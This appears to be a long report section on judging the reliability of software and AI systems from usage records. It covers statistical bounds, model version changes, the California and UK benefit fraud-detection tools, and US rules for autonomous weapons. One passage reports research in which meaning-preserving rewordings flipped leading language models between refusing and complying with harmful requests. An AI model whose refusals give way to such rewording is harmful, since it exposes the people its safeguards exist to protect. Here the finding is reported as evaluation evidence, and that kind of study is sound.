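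If the profile is too weak for the intended use, the buyer can commission more tests or analysis. *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2003) describes using static analysis, which examines code without running it, on commercial software. The buyer can also limit the harm from a failure by isolating the software, blocking unneeded features, checking its results with a separate program or adding a physical interlock.

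Bishop and colleagues also give a formula for how reliability should grow as users report faults and the developer fixes them:

mean time to failure ≥ (e × t) ÷ (N × d)

Here t is the total time in use, N is the number of faults at release, d is the number of times a fault causes a failure before the developer fixes it, and e is about 2.718. The formula is based on a worst case. Users will probably have found any fault that causes frequent failures, and a fault that almost never causes one does little harm. The most damaging faults likely to remain are in between, and cause a failure about once in t years.

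Suppose a program had 10 faults at release, 1,000 customers have run it for a year, and the developer fixes each fault after one failure. The formula gives a mean time to failure of at least 272 years. If each fault causes five failures before the developer fixes it, the guaranteed minimum falls to 54 years. Now suppose an upgrade adds five new faults, and customers have used the upgraded program for a total of 10 years. Even with immediate fixes, the guaranteed minimum is below 5.4 years, because customers have had little time to encounter the new faults. A program that keeps gaining features may never become more reliable, however long it has been on sale.

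The formula's weak point is that nobody knows N, the number of faults a program had at release. The formula also assumes that each fix works and introduces no new fault.

Bishop and colleagues illustrate their approach with DUST-EXPERT, an expert system (an early kind of AI) that advised factories on handling explosive dusts. The target was fewer than one dangerous answer in 100 consultations, and the developers used statistical tests to show fewer than one in 1,000. DUST-EXPERT relied on Microsoft Windows, a commercial C++ compiler and a version of the programming language Prolog. For each of these, the safety case listed what could go wrong and how someone would detect it. A Windows failure would probably be obvious because the program would crash or freeze. A compiler error might silently change the advice, so the developers added separate code checks and tests. Field data counted only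 as evidence that this underlying software worked correctly.

### What a clean record proves

The value of a record with no failures follows from a short calculation. If each use has a probability p of failure and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives such a record at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately:

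upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n

A record of 3,000 uses without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but no stronger claim. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. By the same standard, 100 uses without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3%.

Even a few failures make the same claim much more expensive:

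| Failures seen | Uses needed to support "below 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,510 |

Most of the AI systems covered so far make mistakes far more often than this, so a reviewer would estimate the error rate by counting mistakes. If a checker finds 30 wrong answers among 3,000, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. A busy hospital or benefits office could collect that many cases in weeks, and most of the work would be checking them.

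### One failure in a billion hours

For the most critical software, a record of past use cannot realistically be long enough to prove the required reliability. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

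By the same rule, showing a failure rate below one in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated that if a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, testers would have to wait over a million years for a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

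Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they derive:

chance of surviving another t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

where T is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours, an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and only a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. A clean record therefore supports confidence for about as long again as the record itself.

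The method still fails if faults are fixed as they are found. In one set of test data for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testing had found the faults that cause frequent failures early on, and those that remained rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement of six experimental programs to the reliability that aviation requires. Finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

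They found one exception, for systems that make decisions infrequently. If a system makes one decision a day, a computer can run through years of its decisions in minutes. At a tenth of a second per test, reaching the same target would take about 1.3 years. Many AI systems that sort cases or documents make decisions far less often than a computer could run them. But someone also has to check whether each answer was right, and for a medical summary or a benefit decision this takes far longer than producing the answer.

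Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argued that nobody could have known the switches were this reliable before they had been in use for a very long time, not that such software was impossible to build.

### How standards bodies and critics replied

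DO-178B set no numerical limit for software errors, because its drafters had no confidence in the available ways of estimating them, and instead required developers to follow good practice. Littlewood and Strigini thought this amounted to requiring a very low failure rate and then, since nobody could prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". By contrast, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, though it also states that the highest levels of reliability are hard to demonstrate that way.

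In a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described two unwelcome responses to the 1993 paper. Some engineers they respected wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether. Others cited the paper in defence of DO-178B, arguing that if nobody could prove the number, a standard was right not to ask for it.

The strongest evidence for the aviation approach is its results. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That record is impressive, though it depends on how one separates a software failure from a bad specification that the software followed correctly. It also comes from software that developers built under the process from the start, so it doesn't support the case for a system that skipped the process.

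Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that their 1993 paper had set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability one can justify, though many readers had taken it to rule out anything below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They said that what one can show depends on the system and on how much evidence is practical to gather. By then, faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, and the limit was often whether one could trust the test equipment and whatever judged the answers.

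### Combining past use with other evidence

If testing alone cannot support the claim, a reviewer can try to add other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian model represents prior belief with two numbers. In the simplest version, one is fixed at 1 and the other, b, counts as extra failure-free hours. After T hours without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3 ÷ (b + T). To take an example in uses rather than hours, if good development records and results from a similar product justify counting 2,000 extra failure-free uses, another 1,000 observed uses without failure are enough to support "below 1 in 1,000".

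The result then depends on who sets the credit and on what basis. A reviewer who has tested a program for 1,000 hours needs a credit of 999,000 hours to claim that it will probably run for a million hours without failing, so the test contributes almost nothing. A supplier's good reputation doesn't justify a credit anywhere near that large. If a company's method has succeeded on all ten of its earlier projects, and the reviewer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is 11 in 12. Even that estimate holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

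In 2011 they put more weight on the probability that a program has no relevant fault at all. Careful design and proof are mainly attempts to eliminate faults, so it is more natural to treat them as evidence of perfection than of a particular failure rate. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that a program is free of dangerous faults and has no idea how often it would fail if it isn't. After any number of clean uses, the chance of the same number again is at least 83%, compared with 50% for the observer who started with no knowledge. If the initial belief in perfection is 90%, the figure is at least 97%. The chances are this high because a program that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails very rarely will probably survive the next stretch too.

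This argument might work for a small shutdown program in a power station, but it is little use for a learned model. Nobody believes that a sepsis model or a language model never makes mistakes, so the initial probability of perfection is zero. The argument might apply to a simple program around the model, such as one that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum.

Another common proposal is to have a second system check the first. If two systems each fail once in 100 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10,000. But when separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the second system fails in 10% of the cases where the first one does, both fail once in 1,000 uses, ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An organisation that uses one language model to check another should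 measure this overlap, especially if the two were trained on similar data.

When the combined evidence is still too weak, the remaining option is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred safety analysts from assuming that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its supplier claimed. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection.

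### Did anyone notice the failures?

The rule of three assumes that every failure enters the record. If users notice and report only a share q of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 3 ÷ (q × n). With 3,000 uses, no reported failures and one failure in ten reported, the record supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. If nobody checks for failures, q is zero and the record can't put a limit on the failure rate, however many uses it covers.

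Users notice a crash or a frozen screen, but they may not notice when a language model that summarises medical notes leaves out an allergy. The summary still reads fluently, and a reader who trusts it has no reason to open the original. Two years without complaints is therefore much weaker evidence for such a system than for an engine controller.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the stored outputs. If a reviewer checks 3,000 of a million outputs against their sources and finds no serious error, the reviewer can claim a serious error rate below 1 in 1,000 for the whole period. The strength of the claim depends on how many outputs were checked, not on how many were stored. Checking 3,000 outputs at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. The sample must be random because outputs that someone complained about, or that a supplier selected, may not be typical.

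### Were the conditions similar, and the uses independent?

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to use a record from one set of conditions to predict reliability in another. As with the surplus aircraft, a good record in one job may not carry over to the next. An engineer can test a bridge under a heavier load than it will ever carry and infer that it will survive a lighter one. This does not work for software, because a tiny change in the input can turn a correct answer into a failure.

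Language models are sensitive to the form of a request. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in form that preserved a request's meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A clean record of use by staff who write careful English in a standard template is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to members of the public typing on their phones.

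The uses also have to be independent. Suppose an agency's 3,000 failure-free uses consist of 30 standard questions, each asked 100 times. If the model handles repeats of a question identically, the agency has only 30 tests, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10. If the answers vary, the evidence is stronger than 30 tests would provide, but weaker than 3,000 separate questions would.

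The rule still holds when answers vary, because it already treats failure as a matter of chance. But variation makes individual failures harder to investigate. If a model gets a certain question wrong one time in five, a reviewer who repeats the question once has an 80% chance of seeing a correct answer and might wrongly dismiss the complaint. Repeating the question ten times reduces the chance of missing the problem to 11%.

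### Is it still the same software?

A record of past use applies only to the version that produced it. Suppose an office has used an AI service 3,000 times in a year without a known failure, while the supplier replaced the model every month. Each version then has 250 uses without a known failure, which is only enough to claim a failure rate below 1.2%. The office can still claim that the average rate over the year was below 1 in 1,000, but that claim doesn't cover the model it will use next month, which has no record yet.

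Conventional software in an aircraft or an infusion pump stays the same until somebody installs an update. But many organisations use a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, and never hold a copy. The supplier can change the model without changing its name, and can also change the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the settings that control how much the answers vary. The customer can alter the system too, by rewriting its own instructions or changing the documents that the model searches. A reviewer would need to know whether any of these had changed to say that two answers came from the same system.

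FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a set of slides on a planned certification framework for AI in air traffic management, suggests putting the training and test data, the algorithms and the trained model's parameters under version control. The slides include a route for approved AI that has since been retrained or moved to another system. The applicant assesses what has changed, looks for gaps in the old documents and produces new ones where needed. This is close to the medical approach to legacy software. But FAA notes that repeatable tests may be possible only for "locked" techniques, which no longer change as they run. The framework's first version covers only uses with low safety stakes.

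Customers of a remote model can seldom meet such a requirement on their own because they never see the parameters. Many suppliers offer a fixed, dated version, but usually only for a limited time. Once the supplier retires it, nobody outside the company can run it on stored inputs, as a reviewer might do with an old hospital score. The customer has to move to a new version, and the evidence for the old one no longer applies directly.

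Logs can disappear even sooner. Suppose an agency sends a model 100 requests a day, the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days and the agency keeps none. After two years the model has handled 73,000 requests, and a reviewer can examine only the last 3,000. That is enough to judge the current version, but if the model gave bad advice in the first month of the emergency, the evidence is gone. The agency could avoid this by storing each input and output with the date, the version name, its own instructions and any documents the model retrieved. Such logs may contain medical or financial details, so keeping them creates a privacy risk the agency has to manage.

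### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A customer can test for unannounced changes by regularly asking the model a fixed set of questions. Because a language model's answers vary, different wording on two days does not prove that the model has changed. The customer has to ask each question several times in each round of testing and compare the pattern of answers between rounds.

Large changes can be detected with small samples. If a model used to refuse a certain type of request 5% of the time and now refuses it 20% of the time, about 75 requests from before the change and 75 from after give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A program can count the refusals, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is correct. Detecting smaller changes in accuracy takes far more work. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the customer needs about 1,140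 checked answers from each period. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, it needs about 7,700 from each.

These tests may reveal that the model has changed without showing whether it has become worse at the customer's work, and a model that passes may still have changed on questions outside the set. The customer also has to start testing before the model changes, because it cannot collect the earlier answers once the old version is gone. An organisation that adopts a model in an emergency could run a few hundred questions on the first day and store the answers. This would take little time and give a later reviewer a baseline.

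### Statistical certification of learned models

Levy and Perl propose certifying AI systems with a numerical threshold. A regulator would first decide what probability of failure is acceptable and for what range of inputs. The developer or an assessor would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and compare it with that threshold. This keeps the political judgement about acceptable risk separate from the measurement. It also makes the result of a retest clear, because a changed model is checked against the same threshold.

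The measurement uses a method called RoMA, which takes an input that the model classifies correctly and creates many slightly altered copies, for example an image with small random changes. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be converted to one, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the model's confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set level. An extended version, gRoMA, averages the results over a random sample of inputs in a category. Neither method needs access to the model's internals.

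The bell curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates much lower than direct counting could show. If the average score lies six standard deviations below the danger level, the curve implies about one failure in a billion, even if the tester has run only 1,000 copies and seen no failures. By the rule of three, those 1,000 runs alone support only a rate below 3 in 1,000. The one-in-a-billion estimate depends on assuming that the curve holds far beyond the data, where nobody has checked it.

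Levy and Perl report a comparison of RoMA with exact calculations on small networks of 300 neurons, designed to prevent aircraft collisions. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That is encouraging for moderate failure rates, but if the 1% means percentage points, it is little evidence that the method can distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a thousand. They acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption does not always hold, for example for language models given text with random typing errors.

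The averaging step is demanding too. gRoMA limits its sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires few assumptions about the data. For scores between 0 and 1, estimating the true average to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million sampled inputs. The method measures resistance to small random changes around known examples, so it would not detect a sepsis model that gives stable, confident and wrong predictions for a whole group of patients.

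For a system already in use, a reviewer can often take the simpler approach of drawing real cases at random from the logs, having people check the answers, and applying the rule of three or an ordinary confidence interval. A regulator could set the threshold beforehand, as Levy and Perl suggest. This method doesn't assume a bell curve, and the inputs come from the people the system serves. It cannot support claims of one failure in a billion, but few hospital or office systems need them. The main drawback is that the reviewer must repeat the work whenever the model changes. At 3,000 checked answers per version, ten minutes per answer and four new versions a year, checking would take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

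## Fraud-detection software in pandemic benefit programmes

Checking a random sample of stored outputs works only if someone can tell which outputs were wrong. In benefit fraud, the claimant is the one who knows whether a claim is honest, and many claimants never answer the agency's letters. No product regulator reviews this software, and the federal rules on high-impact AI do not bind state agencies. A later reviewer has to rely on appeals, identity checks, audits and documents that campaigners obtained by request.

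### California stops 1.1 million claims

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) pays the state's unemployment benefit. In December 2020 it hired Pondera, a fraud-detection company that Thomson Reuters had bought that year, to screen nearly 10 million pandemic claims. The screening flagged 1.1 million claims as potentially fraudulent, and EDD stopped paying them without warning the claimants, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). California Globe's *EDD Suspends 1.4 Million Unemployment Claims Due To $2 billion Fraud Concerns* (2021) reproduces the public notice of 3 January, in which EDD said it had already suspended payment. To restart payments, claimants had to prove their identity, mostly through a new online service, ID.me. More than 600,000 did so, after several weeks without payment.

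That is about 55% of the 1.1 million, so the claim that more than half were legitimate holds up. But it is a count of people who passed an identity check. Someone can prove their identity and still have lied about being out of work, and an honest claimant can fail to complete the check. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives EDD's earlier count, which shows how much was unknown at first:

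| Status on 18 February 2021 | Claims |
|---|---|
| Identity verified | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

On these figures, between 6% and 63% of the flags could have been correct. The lower figure counts only known or suspected fraud, while the higher one counts everyone who had not verified their identity. Roughly 190,000 more people verified later, so not having verified by February was poor evidence of fraud.

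TPG Online Daily reported that the screening first flagged 3.5 million claims, of which EDD had already disqualified about 1.9 million. If the tool was right about all of those, it was wrong much less than half the time, but EDD's earlier decisions are weak confirmation because it had been disqualifying huge numbers of claims merely for paperwork that had not arrived.

### Rules or machine learning?

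The *Fraud Tools Assessment*, a later review by California's Employment Development Department (EDD) of its own tools, describes "business rule logic" and rule codes that generated alerts. The software compared claims with lists, such as records of people in jail, and looked for details that several claimants shared, such as a home or email address. In January 2022, EDD and Thomson Reuters recalibrated the rules to flag fewer legitimate claimants.

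The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained Pondera's design documents from other jurisdictions and found that the company also gave people a risk score, using the outcomes of past investigations to "fine tune" it. That could have involved machine learning, but none of these records shows a learned model in use in California in December 2020. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the California system relied mainly on fixed rules, which EDD partly defined.

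Fixed rules should be easier to review, because an auditor can count the false alarms each one caused. A match with a prison register may nearly always be right, while a rule about shared addresses could wrongly flag large families and flatmates. But EDD said some information about the tool remained proprietary and that it would ask for new contract terms to get it. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Thomson Reuters over what it called an opaque algorithm.

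EDD compared the tool's output with its own final decision on each claim but published no error rates, so its assessment does not show how accurate the tool was. The department published a checklist of eight features, including street-level maps, and found that the tool had all of them. It also credited the tool with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020. That total must include claims from outside the 1.1 million, because fewer than 500,000 of those remain after excluding the legitimate ones.

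Up to the end of 2022, 2,624,336 people failed ID.me's identity check, and the company's estimate of fraud prevented was slightly higher, at 2,638,764. For the first eleven months of 2023, the estimate for unemployment claims was about half the number of failures, 78,247 out of 161,044, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023). Either fraudsters had become much rarer among those who failed, or the earlier estimate had counted too many honest people as fraudsters.

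### What a reversal rate can show

Appeals offer a more independent check, because an administrative law judge looks at the case afresh. During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims on procedural grounds, nearly always because identity documents had not arrived in time or EDD had not processed them. Each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of the disqualified claimants appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's action in 78% of cases.

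It would be wrong to conclude that 78% of the 3.4 million disqualifications were mistakes, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Two invented agencies show how far a reversal rate can mislead in either direction:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims stopped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate claims among them | 300 | 600 |
| True error rate | 30% | 60% |
| Appeals | 100 | 100 |
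| Appeals that succeed | 80 | 40 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 80% | 40% |
| Reversals as a share of all stopped claims | 8% | 4% |

Agency A mostly stops organised criminals, who rarely appeal because they don't want to face a judge. Most of its appeals therefore come from honest people, and its reversal rate of 80% greatly overstates its error rate. Agency B stops many honest people who have moved house or lost their papers. All 100 people who appeal are honest, but 60 lose because they cannot produce the documents. B's reversal rate of 40% therefore understates its error rate, and B looks better than A although it makes twice as many mistakes.

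An agency would prefer to quote the figure in the last row, which for California is about 4.6%, or 156,000 reversals out of 3.4 million disqualifications. If the judges were right, the error rate was at least that high and at most nearly 99%, since they upheld EDD in only about 44,000 cases. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that EDD improperly denied benefits to about a million workers during the pandemic, which is well inside that range.

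Comparing agencies can be more informative than looking at one agency's rate. Between 2019 and 2021, judges overturned more than half of the decisions against workers by California's EDD on appeal, compared with less than a quarter in other states. Honest people are presumably more likely to appeal in every state, so that alone does not easily explain the gap.

Appeals also can't be used to measure the fraud that the software missed, because people who were paid had no reason to appeal. The screening let through nearly 9 million claims. If 1% of them were fraudulent, that would be almost 90,000 claims, more than the number of flagged claims known or suspected to be fraudulent in February 2021. The remedy is to investigate a random sample of claims from each group, including those the software passed and those whose claimants never replied. The Legislative Analyst's Office proposed a partial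 version, in which the State Auditor and appeal judges would re-examine a random sample of denials.

Audits can also correct the figures an agency reports about its own decisions. EDD had told the legislature that it disqualified or denied 705,000 claims up to June 2021. It had left out the 3.4 million procedural disqualifications because it did not consider those workers to have been "found ineligible".

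### Britain's model for benefit advances

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. After applications moved online, DWP received about 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. This fraud occurred before the pandemic, so the model that followed was less of an emergency measure than California's screening.

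The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. The model estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent, and DWP pauses payment of those above a threshold until a caseworker decides. The caseworker does not see the score and is not told that the model made the referral. DWP introduced the model in 2021–22 and has used it to flag requests since May 2022, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

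Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* describes the National Audit Office (NAO) report of July 2022 as the first public confirmation of the algorithm, after DWP had refused many information requests. A year later, the NAO warned that such models carry an inherent risk of bias and noted some evidence of bias towards older claimants, as UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports.

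DWP analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 and said in its accounts that there were no "immediate concerns of discrimination", but did not publish the analysis. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

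In July 2025 DWP published a fuller assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering the year to March 2025. It compares age groups with people aged 35 to 44, and other groups with UK nationals or people who reported no illness:

| Group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
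| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The evidence of a fault is clearest for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them far more often, and those referrals were less likely to be correct. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, which would fit a higher rate of fraud in requests made under non-UK identities. But non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely to have a request stopped that staff then approved.

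DWP counted a referral as correct if the caseworker refused the advance. If staff wrongly refused people who could not quickly find their documents, those refusals would make the model look accurate, and might also have trained it to flag similar people. DWP could not test the model for bias by race or sex because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told MPs DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

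### Three times better than chance

DWP planned for the selection problem. It sends caseworkers a random sample of requests, including some the model rated low-risk, so it can look for fraud the model missed. It found that the model's referrals were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in the random sample.

That ratio alone is not enough to work out how many of the people the model stopped were honest, because the answer also depends on how common fraud was. If 1% of the random sample were fraudulent, only about 3% of referrals would be correct. DWP estimated that fraud and error made up between zero and £60 million of £800 million in advances, or at most 7.5% by value. If 7.5% of the requests in the sample were fraudulent, about 22% of referrals would be correct, and nearly four in five people stopped would still be honest.

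The model's direct results are small. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), wrote that it led staff to reject about 7,000 requests in three years and saved less than £5 million. If the ratio of 2.9 held throughout, the 7,000 rejections came from about 32,000 referrals at the favourable rate or 240,000 at the unfavourable one. DWP has no estimate of what the model cost. Schofield argued that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud, which is plausible but does not show what the model added.

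He also said that DWP had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances. But caseworkers were already deciding a random sample of requests, and publishing the share they refused would provide much of that information. DWP does use random sampling to measure overpayments across Universal Credit as a whole, which catches errors in claims that nobody flagged. Overpayments fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5% in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

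DWP decided to keep the model and retrain it. In December 2025 it published a transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but withheld 17 fields, including the model's version and training data, to avoid helping fraudsters. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects EU citizens' rights in Britain, looked into the nationality disparity and took no further action. The IMA reports in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that DWP showed it classified information and assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That assurance doesn't rule out a disparity, since other inputs can vary with nationality. DWP also sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness with the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July.

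### Losses to fraud and weeks without money

The agencies had good reason to act. California estimated suspected or confirmed fraud during the pandemic at about $20 billion. An audit summarised by the California State Assembly estimated that claims in prisoners' names alone came to $810 million. EDD's director called the fraud "a criminal assault", and KQED reported that one address had received $2 million in fraudulent payments. Money paid to a gang is hard to recover, so checking claims before payment is more useful than checking them afterwards. DWP argues that without its model it would have to either do nothing or demand evidence from everyone. It also found that honest people whom the model flagged typically waited only one extra day.

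Claimants answer that the agencies count the losses to fraud more carefully than the harm to honest people. The Legislative Analyst's Office traced 94% of California's suspected fraud to temporary federal programmes that lacked basic safeguards. It thought EDD's figure of $1.3 billion for the state's own programme was too high, because EDD had treated people who did not confirm their identity as fraudsters, though some had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply. Fraud in the state programme might have been as low as $100 million. In Britain, the Public Law Project (2024) argued in a legal letter for the Work Rights Centre that DWP's use of automation to suspend payments and sort requests for advances was unlawful.

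The Legislative Analyst's Office said EDD could have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying. This would have helped legitimate claimants but risked paying more fraudulent claims. At the average state benefit of about $330 a week, stopping 600,000 legitimate claims for four weeks withheld roughly $790 million. Paying the other 500,000 for the same period would have cost up to $660 million, if all were fraudulent. The choice was not obvious, because the legitimate payments were delayed, while money paid on fraudulent claims might never have been recovered. EDD could have stopped claims with the strongest evidence of fraud at once, such as those in prisoners' names, and given notice to the rest.

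### What the agencies owe for past decisions

Neither agency withdrew its tool. EDD was still using the Pondera software in late 2023. Better rules and retrained models help future claimants, but they don't compensate people whose claims the old version wrongly stopped.

People who proved their identity were owed payment for the weeks they had missed as well as for later weeks. EDD should have had a way to restore payments before it stopped them, especially after September 2020, when it told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit cards with no plan for unfreezing those that belonged to honest people.

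Claims are harder to correct when the claimant never replied. If EDD kept the data, it could run the recalibrated rules on the claims from December 2020 and reopen any that the new rules would pass. It would need to contact people by post as well as email, since 454,000 had not opened the email, and explain why it stopped their claims and how to get the money. If a random audit finds that a rule was usually wrong, the agency could reopen every claim that the rule stopped, without waiting for appeals.

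In Britain, people can appeal against a refused advance or ask again, but DWP has no separate process for decisions that began with the model. The 7,000 refusals are few enough to check individually. At half an hour each, this would take 3,500 hours, about two people's work for a year. Checking a random sample of 400 first would give the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points, which would show whether the full check was worth doing.

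## Military AI fielded under urgent need

An army cannot undo a strike on the wrong vehicle, so it has a strong reason to test a weapon before using it. But in a war, troops may die waiting for the weapon, and military rules let officials shorten the checks. The US rules are a useful example because the government has published its policy on autonomous weapons, including the waiver for urgent need.

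### The checks before a weapon enters service

A new American weapon normally goes through two kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers check whether it meets its specification. In operational testing, troops use it under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to defeat it. Military lawyers also review whether the weapon complies with the law, including the law of war. Congress set up an independent office in 1983 to oversee operational testing, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) recounts this history in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

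Weapons that can act on their own also come under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an updated version of a directive first issued in 2012. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets, but it engages only those an operator has selected.

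The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The official text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), lists what these officials must verify:

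| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and doctrine have shown that it works |
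| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed reliability and performance, and have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the system to correct unintended behaviour |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

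"Fielding" covers any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the review by calling a weapon in combat an experiment.

Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. War on the Rocks defends these exemptions, arguing that existing reviews are enough for such systems, some of which are decades old. The department's acquisition guidance is supposed to require a written record of why each weapon is exempt. A later reviewer could start with that record.

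It is unclear how often the senior review takes place. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. According to Breaking Defense (2023), this could mean that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or that officials had waived the review.

### What the waiver removes

In cases of urgent military need, the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. It can cover only section 4 of the directive, which sets out the senior review, and paragraph 1.2.c, which makes the review compulsory. These duties stay in force:

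- the service must test the weapon rigorously and realistically, however it buys the weapon;
- its lawyers must review the weapon's legality;
- the design must still allow appropriate human judgement;
- troops must use the weapon with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war;
- the service must monitor it after fielding and retest it after changes.

A waiver formally removes only the senior officials' approval, and the testing requirement stays in place. But those officials would also have verified that the tests and the legal review had taken place. Without them, the service that wants the weapon may be the only body checking its own work, unless the central test office oversees that programme. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes".

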